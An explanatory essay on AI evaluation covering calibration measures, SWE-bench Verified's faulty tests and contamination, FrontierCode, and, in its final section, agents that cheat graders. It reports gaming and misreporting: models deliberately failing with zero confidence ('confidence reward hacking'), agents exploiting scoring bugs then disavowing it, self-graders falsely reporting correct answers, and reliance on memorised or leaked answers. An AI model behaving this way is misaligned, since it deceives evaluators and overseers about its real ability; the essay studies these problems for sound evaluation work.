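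A strategic forecaster also says 50% for the toss. It then says 50% again for the event it knows won't happen if the toss came up heads, or for the event it knows will happen if the toss came up tails. Every block then contains two forecasts of 50%, one of which comes true, so the ECE is zero. The Brier score doubles from 0.083 to 0.167 because the forecaster has said 50% a hundred times about events whose results it already knew.

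The example is artificial, but Haghtalab and colleagues show that the weakness is widespread. They study the smooth calibration error, which is similar to ECE but has no hard boundaries between groups. They prove that some strategy scores far better than honest forecasting on any long sequence of independent events whose probabilities are not close to 0 or 1. A tester can prevent this by collecting every forecast before revealing any outcome, as most tests of language models do, but a forecaster can still report the base rate.

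### The choice of groups

ECE also depends on how the tester groups the forecasts. With too few groups, real errors cancel out. The hypothetical hospital model had an ECE of 0.20, but it would score 0.10 if all its patients were in a single group. With too many groups, each one holds so few cases that chance dominates. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, calculate that an honest forecaster with n varied forecasts in m groups should expect an ECE of roughly √(m/n) from chance alone, compared with roughly 1/√n for a constant forecaster. For 10,000 forecasts, the honest forecaster's expected ECE is about 0.02 with 5 groups and 0.45 with 2,000, while the constant forecaster's stays near 0.01.

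Changing the number of groups used to compute ECE can reverse a comparison between real models. Lu and colleagues scored many versions of one image classifier, trained on different subsets of the same data, with 5 groups and then with 2,000. The relationship between ECE and predictive quality flipped, though only the number of groups had changed. A tester who reports ECE without the grouping rule therefore omits a choice that can determine the ranking.

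### Measures that make honesty the best policy

A calibration measure is truthful if, like a proper scoring rule, it gives the best expected score to honest forecasts. A measure that gives every forecaster zero meets this definition, so a useful measure must also be complete, meaning that the error of a calibrated forecaster shrinks to zero as cases accumulate, and sound, meaning that the error of a miscalibrated one does not. The Brier score is truthful but not complete, because a forecaster who correctly says 50% for every toss of a fair coin scores 0.25 however many tosses there are.

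Hartline and colleagues found the first measure with all three properties, for yes-or-no forecasts whose outcomes arrive together. They call it the averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB. It splits the forecasts at a boundary q, adds up forecast minus outcome on each side, squares the two totals and adds them:

ATB = average over q of (1/T²) × [(Σ (r − y) for forecasts below q)² + (Σ (r − y) for the rest)²]

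Here r is a forecast, y is its outcome (1 or 0), T is the number of cases, and q is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

This works because the variances of independent outcomes add up. If the informed forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, its expected squared miss is 4.5 in each group of 50. The total is 9, the same as in a single group of 100, so an honest forecaster gains nothing by merging groups. ECE uses absolute misses, which don't add up this way. The expected absolute miss is about 1.7 in each separate group, or about 3.3 in total, but only 2.4 when the groups are merged. Ordinary squared versions of ECE have a similar flaw because they divide each group's squared miss by the group's size, which makes large groups look better. Hartline and colleagues instead divide everything by T².

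For systems that choose among more than two labels, Lu and colleagues extend the idea by treating each label as its own yes-or-no question and averaging the errors. But most people who report calibration look only at the model's top label and its confidence in that label. A truthful yes-or-no measure stops being truthful there because the model chooses which label to put on top. A label with a 50% chance of being right contributes a variance of 0.25, while one with a 10% chance contributes 0.09, so a model could score better by putting an unlikely label on top. Lu and colleagues add a penalty for wrong top labels, which raises those two figures to 0.75 and 0.99. The penalty adds at most 1/n to the score for a sample of size n, so it disappears in large samples.

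*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, August 2026) proves that no complete and sound calibration measure can be perfectly truthful when outcomes arrive one at a time, even if the outcomes are independent. Haghtalab and colleagues had already found a partial solution. Their measure scores a random selection of the time steps, so a forecaster can't tell which past errors will count. Under this measure, honesty is never worse than the best strategy by more than a constant factor.

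Their simplest illustration has n coin tosses followed by n events that are certain to happen. Very occasionally every toss comes up tails. The honest record then contains n forecasts of 50% that never came true, which looks terrible. If the forecaster keeps saying 50% during the certain events, half of its 50% forecasts come true and the record looks perfect. A measure that can recognise good and bad calibration, and that ignores the order of events, will prefer the dishonest record. (A longer argument covers measures that do take order into account.)

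For 50 tosses, such a run has a chance of about one in 10¹⁵, which suggests that the impossibility may matter little in practice. Gokul and colleagues take an existing measure, subtract an allowance for ordinary sampling error, and add a Brier score with a small weight to penalize every false forecast. The maximum gain from strategic forecasting then shrinks almost exponentially as the sequence grows.

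Truthfulness holds only on average, so a single test can favour the less informed forecaster. On the 100 events above, the constant forecaster has the better ATB, 0.0001 against 0.0004. If the true chances were 90% and 10% and there were always exactly 50 events of each sort, the two would tie on average, at 0.0009. The informed forecaster comes out ahead only when the events are a random draw from a larger population, with an expected 0.0009 against 0.0025. Even then, its lead shrinks in large samples, because completeness requires both scores to approach zero. A truthful measure gives a forecaster no reason to hide what it knows, but it doesn't reliably show how much the forecaster knows. Truthfulness is also guaranteed only for independent outcomes, a condition that a run of cases from one flu outbreak would violate.

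### What post-training does to calibration

Developers mostly train and select language models for things other than a good ECE, so training rarely pushes models to fake one, but their calibration tends to suffer from neglect. Post-training uses example replies, human preferences or rewards for right answers to turn a pretrained text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known early evidence that this can harm calibration. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, and post-training made the match significantly worse.

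Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They also separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat template, the fixed layout that marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant. Averaging their results on MMLU gives:

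| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 68.1% | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Post-trained, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Post-trained, chat template | 72.9% | 0.22 | 0.23 |

ECE more than tripled while accuracy rose. The Brier scores are more convincing because ECE misleads so easily. They also got worse, so more informative forecasts don't fully explain the rise in ECE. The averages cover a wide range, from 0.06 to 0.11 for the larger Llama 3.1 model and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smaller Gemma 3.

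Part of the problem is that these models are more confident in answers attributed to them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model an answer as either its own or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average for the model's "own" answers, depending on how they asked. Attributing the answer to the user therefore improves calibration without retraining. ECE also depends on how confidence is measured. The larger Llama model had an ECE of 0.11 when they read its confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters and 0.41 when they asked it for a percentage, so two published ECEs for the same model may not measure the same thing.

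In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Apple researchers Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose a theory of why post-training has this effect. They asked each question 50 times, grouped the replies by meaning, and treated the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence in that answer. In over 650 evaluations on trivia and maths questions, nearly all the pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters.

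Pretraining uses a proper scoring rule, the log loss. A model that is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time could reduce its loss by moving some probability away from its top answer, and Nakkiran and colleagues argue that long training will make improvements this easy. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such improvements remain, but they only conjecture that training removes them. Training on human preferences or on rewards for correctness generally uses no proper score, so nothing in it pushes towards calibration. Results from three related versions of the Mistral 7B model fit this account. The pretrained version and one further trained on example replies were fairly well calibrated, but one also trained on preferences was not.

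The theory also requires a model to be able to predict its answer fairly well before it starts to reply. Step-by-step reasoning breaks that condition, and on maths problems it made pretrained models underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the 50 replies.

Some recent frontier models are overconfident, while others are close to calibrated or underconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but answered about 82% of questions correctly. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a small private multiple-choice test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score and was consistently underconfident. Two models beat the human tester, though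 one tester is a weak baseline, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. More capable models aren't always better calibrated either. On a test of mathematical proofs in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3 had the second-best results but an ECE of 0.27, more than twice that of GPT-5.2.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that this happens because training optimises what developers measure, and they generally don't measure calibration. That is a good reason to measure it, and to choose the measure carefully. If developers began to compete on ECE, constant forecasts would be the easiest way to win.

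### Paying for calibration during training

Developers can instead build a proper score into training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which has the same flaw as accuracy scoring. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q with every answer and subtract a Brier penalty:

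reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at the same confidence loses 0.81.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and it is then p − p(1 − p), or p². This increases with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with a confidence of zero, is perfectly calibrated but earns a reward of zero. The Brier penalty alone would give −p(1 − p), which is zero for both a certain success and a certain failure.

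The reward is related to the scoring rules of Kalai and colleagues, which penalize a wrong answer more as the confidence threshold for answering rises. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging such rules over many thresholds produces rewards of this type. Damani and colleagues' reward is the average that gives a threshold t the weight 2(1 − t), so low thresholds count more than high ones.

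Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They tested it on held-out HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, common sense and maths.

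| | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, usual reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA, with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Six other sets, usual reward | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Six other sets, with Brier penalty | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the usual reward was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, the scores it would get by reporting 100% confidence every time. The new reward cut ECE to 0.03, but a model with the same 62.1% accuracy could get almost zero by always reporting 62% confidence. That model's Brier score would be about 0.235, not far above the 0.21 achieved with the new reward. AUROC is better evidence that the model learned which of its answers were more likely to be right. It rose from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.69, and held up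 on the other datasets.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the reward itself. When Damani and colleagues told the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right, did almost as well as the new reward on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. The classifier had a higher AUROC than the new reward on the maths questions it was trained for, but it carried over less well to other subjects. The model trained with the new reward still had an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions, which Damani and colleagues acknowledge is large, and it could be highly confident in several contradictory answers to the same question.

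The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. Tan and colleagues used different rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a similarly modified HotpotQA and measured the model's accuracy.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
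| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the Brier penalty alone, the model learned to fail on purpose by giving replies such as "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. The double penalty made the model give up selectively. Under that reward, an honest attempt earns less than a deliberate failure if its chance of success is below 50%. With the log score, the cut-off is about 65%. Accuracy therefore fell most, in relative terms, on the hard questions. An overall calibration score would not reveal this, because a model that gives wrong answers with zero confidence is calibrated.

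Tan and colleagues also list three conditions a reward must meet to avoid the problem. It must rise with confidence when the answer is right and fall with confidence when the answer is wrong, it must be proper, and the expected reward for an honest answer must rise with the chance of being right. These conditions describe incentives and do not guarantee that training will go well. One reward that met all three still cut accuracy on the easy questions of a maths set from 53% to 33%. Conversely, the double penalty did almost no harm on another maths set. Both papers used models with about 7 billion parameters or fewer, so they provide little evidence about how such rewards behave in frontier models.

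### Reading ECE beside other scores

Statisticians have known since at least the 1980s that good calibration does not imply accurate forecasts, and many would reply that ECE is a diagnostic meant to be read alongside a measure of discrimination or a proper score. In the two-forecaster example, reading them together is enough. Nobody who saw the Brier scores or the AUROCs would prefer the constant forecaster, and the ECE would still show that the informed forecaster's probabilities were off by about 3 points.

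Discrimination is also useful by itself. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open geometry conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, then give each a probability. On the 87 that survived an audit, the AUROC was 0.71. Someone deciding which conjecture to try first could rank them by these probabilities even if every one were too high.

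The reply works when a proper score decides which model is better, and when the people comparing models use the same cases, obtain the confidences in the same way and state how they grouped them. ECE can then help explain the result. When the Brier score is poor, a high ECE means that adjusting the probabilities may fix much of the problem, and a low ECE means that the model needs better information. Both scores describe only the test cases, and calibration can decay later, as it did in the hospital models that Kopanitsa studied.

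The reply is weaker when ECE has its own target, because a model might meet that target without giving more informative forecasts. GPT-5.6-sol, for example, gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. If a developer changed every confidence to 82%, the ECE would fall from about 0.16 to nearly zero, but the Brier score would improve only from about 0.17 to 0.15, and users would know less than before about which answers to check. Requiring a minimum AUROC as well would stop a model from passing with one constant number, but a developer could still meet that minimum and then work only on lowering ECE. Some AI agents have become better calibrated without getting any better at telling their successes from their failures.

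## SWE-bench Verified: how a coding benchmark lost its value

A careful scoring rule doesn't help much if the test questions are faulty or the models have already seen the answers. Both problems affected SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. It became the standard measure of how well language models write software, and companies routinely quoted their scores on it when they launched a model. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

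The tasks come from SWE-bench, a larger benchmark from 2023. Each is based on an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) that programmers on one of 12 open-source Python projects have already resolved. The model receives the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. Two groups of tests then check the patch. One group fails on the old code and passes after a correct fix. The other passes both before and after a correct fix, so a failure there means the patch broke something else. The model never sees the tests, and it gets credit only if its patch passes all of them.

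This makes grading automatic, but the projects' own programmers had written the tests to check one particular fix, so some tests rejected correct patches that solved the problem differently. Some issues were too vague to show what the tests would require, and some tests failed only because of how the tester had set up the computer. These problems could make models look weaker than they were. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the Verified set was meant to fix them. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

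### The 2026 audit

Scores rose quickly at first, then slowed. The best models of early 2025 scored 40% to 52%, according to *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The top score had reached 74.9% by around August 2025 but was only 80.9% six months later. OpenAI wanted to know whether models were failing the remaining tasks because of their own limits or because of the tests.

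OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that a correct patch did not need. One test, for example, imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working patch that used any other name would fail. In 26 more, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One of these came from a change that had fixed three issues, and the tests covered all three although the task described only one. The other seven had assorted faults.

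OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had trouble with, and faulty tests can cause that trouble, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4% of the 500. That is still well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had estimated.

METR's result seems to conflict with OpenAI's, but the two reviews measured different things. METR's reviewers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch that the tests had wrongly rejected for only one of them. They were checking whether the tests had rejected a patch they would accept, while OpenAI's engineers were checking whether a test could reject a correct patch. A test can be unfair even when the patch it rejects is wrong. One case in 27 is also consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly 20%.

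### Evidence that models had seen the answers

SWE-bench uses public projects whose fixes are also public. Language models learn from public text and code, so a test item or its answer can easily end up in the training data, a problem called contamination. OpenAI first noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's staff had judged almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the issue didn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

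OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. It gave GPT-5 the issue, the tests and the official fix, along with 15 turns to vary its questions. Another model rated how much each reply revealed. When a reply looked like strong evidence that a model had seen the task before, a further check ruled out that GPT-5 had given away the answer in its questions. All three models could reproduce details of at least some tasks.

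Such a reply is stronger evidence when a good programmer could not easily have guessed it. Given a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing, GPT-5.2 produced the exact line that the programmers had added. Much of that line follows from the hint, but it also checks for a missing password, which the hint doesn't mention. Programming skill alone does not explain how Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, or how Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the issue and the fix when given only a task's ID.

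A model that recalls a task perfectly has seen the material, but it might have solved the task anyway, so recall does not show that its score is too high. OpenAI also published examples of recall rather than the share of tasks that each model remembered. A model that recalls nothing when questioned may still have learned something from the material that helps it.

Researchers can also compare a model's scores on items that resemble its training data with its scores on items that don't. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that found gaps of 32% to 62.5% on two older coding tests. But familiar problems may also be easier, which would produce a gap even without memorised answers. Alternatively, researchers can date every problem and check whether scores fall on those that appeared after the model's training data ends. LiveCodeBench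 collects dated problems for this purpose. A sudden fall at that date is good evidence of contamination, provided the newer problems are no harder.

The 31 near-impossible tasks are more direct evidence about scores than any of these. If a task's description leaves out information that the tests require, a model that passes has either guessed that information or learned it somewhere else. OpenAI's evidence also suggests that models that had seen a task were more likely to pass it because they knew the missing information.

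### Memory and faulty tests on the same tasks

Remembering official fixes raises a model's score and faulty tests lower it, but these effects can't be assumed to cancel out because they often occur on the same tasks. A programmer who has never seen the official fix cannot know that a test requires the name "get_annotation", so their correct solution can fail. A model that remembers the fix can use the name and pass.

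The faulty tasks matter most near the top of the scale. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, a model with perfect skill and no memory of the fixes would score 83.6%. The best score in February 2026 was less than three points below that. The limit is approximate, since OpenAI calls the tasks "extremely difficult or impossible" and a lucky guess might pass some of them. Still, a company that gained another five points would have had trouble showing that the gain came from better programming.

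### Passing the tests and writing usable code

Even a score free of both errors would show only that a patch passes the tests, not that anyone would want it. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project's code, to review patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers came from three of the 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches from five models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had merged (accepted into their code). They approved only 68% of the human patches.

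On average, the five models passed the tests on about 56% of the 95 issues in the sample, but the maintainers would have merged patches for only about 21%. METR treats the 68% as the best result anyone could expect from these reviewers and divides the 21% by it, which raises the models' figure to a little over 30%. METR calculates that the adjusted gap between the tests and the maintainers is 24 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7.

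The maintainers rejected some passing patches because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the issue, so the tests had missed a real error. METR does not call this a limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after review. Better instructions might also solve many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR also found that the maintainers' approval rate was rising more slowly than the test scores, but that result largely disappears when the analysis includes only models that were the best at their release.

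### FrontierCode

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around the question METR asked. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. A patch scores zero if it fails any "blocking" criterion, meaning one that would stop a maintainer from merging it. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Ordinary tests check what the code does, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. The grading program also takes the tests written by the model being tested and runs them on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there would not have caught the bug.

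The second version came out in October 2026. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that, compared with version 1.1, its tasks have 43% more blocking criteria and its reference solutions change 67% more files. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, and on 9 November Claude Fable 5.2 raised the best score to 49.1% (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This is an average score, not a pass rate. Since a blocked patch scores zero and no patch can score above 100%, at least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's attempts must have met every blocking criterion.

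FrontierCode deliberately includes requirements that the task does not state. If an issue describes a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, a thorough programmer is expected to fix both. This is close to what OpenAI's engineers counted as a fault in SWE-bench Verified, but a competent programmer could work out FrontierCode's requirements from the project's code, which was impossible with "get_annotation".

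Whether a patch is mergeable is a matter of judgement. In one FrontierCode task, the model has to send all warning messages through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but the patch failed a blocking criterion because a later change to the function could split the message. Many maintainers would probably object to that code, but some would merge it. METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted, so the result of a mergeability test depends a good deal on who writes the criteria.

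### Whether rankings survive

Many people use a benchmark only to choose between models, so a correct ranking matters more to them than accurate scores. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." He considers them broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. One reason he gives is that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when their scores do not carry over to new data.

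The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers competed for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test, but the order of the models hardly changed, and the leading models did not fall furthest. This suggests that they did not owe their position to quirks of the original test, even after so many attempts on it.

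Those models had largely learned from the same training photographs, which did not include the test photographs, so no team had an advantage from having seen the answers. The new photographs were also harder for every model. These conditions don't hold for language models. Each developer gathers its own data from the web, decides how carefully to filter out test items and chooses how much to train its model on similar tasks. Faulty tests may lower every model's score by a similar amount without changing the ranking, but memorizing test items raises some models' scores more than others.

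*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, gave older and newer language models the same additional training on relevant tasks before testing them. Much of the newer models' apparent advantage disappeared. This is a sensible way to restore the conditions that ImageNet had, but outsiders can rarely retrain the leading commercial models.

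The two versions of FrontierCode allow a small check on more recent models. Cognition published scores for eight models on both.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
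| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

Every score fell, but 24 of the 28 possible pairs stayed in the same order, which supports Hardt. Three of the four reversals involve SWE-2, Cognition's own model, which dropped from third to sixth. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) says the company trained it from Kimi K3. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by about six points on both versions, which doesn't suggest that Cognition had tuned it to the older one. Both tests come from one company and use similar methods, however, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests would be.

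Rankings become much less dependable when scores approach the maximum. Terminal-Bench tests how well models carry out tasks through a computer's command line. On version 2.1, SWE-2 scored 92.8% and GPT-6 Astra 89.9%. The order reversed on the much harder version 4, where SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Astra 57.9%.

A test can also rank models correctly on what it measures but miss a difference that matters at work. In METR's sample, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index, yet Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on these tasks, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A large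 gap between two models on a fresh test is therefore decent evidence of which is better, but a gap of a few points on an old public test is not.

### Successor tests and audit trails

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported similar faults to those in the older test. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are faulty. It withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, five months after making it.

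Some of the faulty tests were too strict, while others were too weak and accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, but the agents did so in only 4.1%. Models can also pass broken tasks. About 30% of the tasks were broken, so a model that passed only the sound ones could score no more than about 70%. To reach the top score, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, whether through weak tests, memory or good guesses.

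Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also have to publish how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would give a second score for that part.

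The second score is probably the most useful item on the list. A model that scores 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified has passed about 405 of the 500 tasks. If it failed all 82 tasks that the audit found faulty, its score on the other 418 would be 97%. If it passed 31 of the 82, its score on the others would be 89%. In the first case it has almost exhausted the sound tasks, while in the second it has considerable room to improve and may have memorized some answers. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate this score for a real model because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published its findings without identifying the faulty tasks.

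Ganhotra wants the same rule for private benchmarks, where it is harder to apply, as FrontierCode shows. Cognition keeps the tasks secret to prevent contamination. It also changed the reference solution in 80% of the tasks, so remembering a project's original fix helps a model less. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the grading, and Cognition ranks its own model on the test. The results on Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page come from Cognition's leaderboard, so they are not an independent check. Cognition claimed at launch that the test was an 81% improvement over others, but its announcement describes this in one place as fewer false positives and in another as fewer misclassifications, which would also include correct patches that the grader rejects. An independent auditor could settle such questions under a confidentiality agreement.

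An audit trail also has drawbacks. Publishing a public test's unstated requirements could let them enter the next model's training data, and paying six engineers per task is expensive. The results also go out of date. In a memory check in February 2026, OpenAI found few cases of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro and no model that could recite a complete fix. In its April announcement of GPT-5.5, OpenAI warned in a footnote to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score that AI companies had seen evidence of memorisation.

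## Agents that pass a test without doing the task

An agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files or search the web over many steps. Like any model, it may pass a test by remembering a published answer. But it can also search for the answer during the test, or tamper with the program that grades it. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating. Of the four Goodhart mechanisms, it is closest to the adversarial one.

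Agents can cheat because an automatic grader checks only part of what people want. Some of the SWE-bench Verified patches passed every test without fixing the bug, and tools give an agent more ways to pass without doing the task.

The word "cheating" need not imply a motive. NIST, the US standards agency, also applies it when an agent breaks no explicit rule. But misunderstanding doesn't explain every case. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code but disavowed such strategies when asked. METR had already tested the tasks on people and agents to make them hard to cheat on.

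### Why training encourages it

If the automatic grader in reinforcement learning gives 1 point for a pass, an honest attempt with probability p of passing earns p points on average, while an exploit that always passes earns 1. Once the model has come across such an exploit, training makes its use more likely. The exploit's advantage over an honest attempt is largest on the hardest tasks, where p is lowest. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* points out that if a training task has no honest solution, only an exploit can earn any reward.

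Audits change the calculation. Suppose an audit catches an exploit with probability d, and a caught exploit loses L points. The exploit then earns (1 − d) − d × L on average, so it beats an honest attempt whenever

d < (1 − p) / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 point, audits need to catch more than 5% of exploits on a task the model can solve honestly 90% of the time, and more than 45% on a task it can solve honestly only 10% of the time. An experiment in IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* is consistent with this. Models graded their own answers, and when audits were infrequent, they learned to report that their answers were right whether or not they were.

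*Reward Hacking Benchmark* also provides some evidence from larger models. It gave 13 models tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%. Of two related DeepSeek models, the one trained mainly through reinforcement learning exploited substantially more on the same tasks, though this is only one pair of models.

It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more. NIST describes a study in which they generally did. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend among the five OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested on hacking tasks, though five models are too few to settle the question. AISI concludes that training methods matter a great deal.

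### What illegitimate passes do to a score

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and passes 80. Reviewers read the transcripts, which record everything the agent did, and decide that 12 of the passes were illegitimate. The score depends on how the tester treats those 12 runs.

| Treatment of the 12 runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Exclude them | 68 / 88 | 77% |
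| Count them as failures | 68 / 100 | 68% |

The grader accepted the agent's work on 80% of the tasks, and the agent passed 68% legitimately. With no way to cheat, its success rate could have been anywhere from 68%, if it had failed all 12 tasks it cheated on, to 80%, if it had solved them all.

Excluding the runs assumes that the agent would have solved those 12 tasks as often as the other 88. This is probably too generous, because cheating helps an agent most on tasks it can't solve. Exclusion can also raise the score. If the agent also tried to cheat in 5 of its 20 failed runs, and the tester excludes those too, the score rises from 80% to 68 / 83, or 82%.

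The best solution is to close the loophole and rerun the tasks. Anthropic did this on BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure facts on the web. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an improved detection program flagged "unintended solutions" that the original had missed. Anthropic marked the 3 in the best single-agent result as wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. The multi-agent result had 11. Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, and the agents solved 8 of them, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

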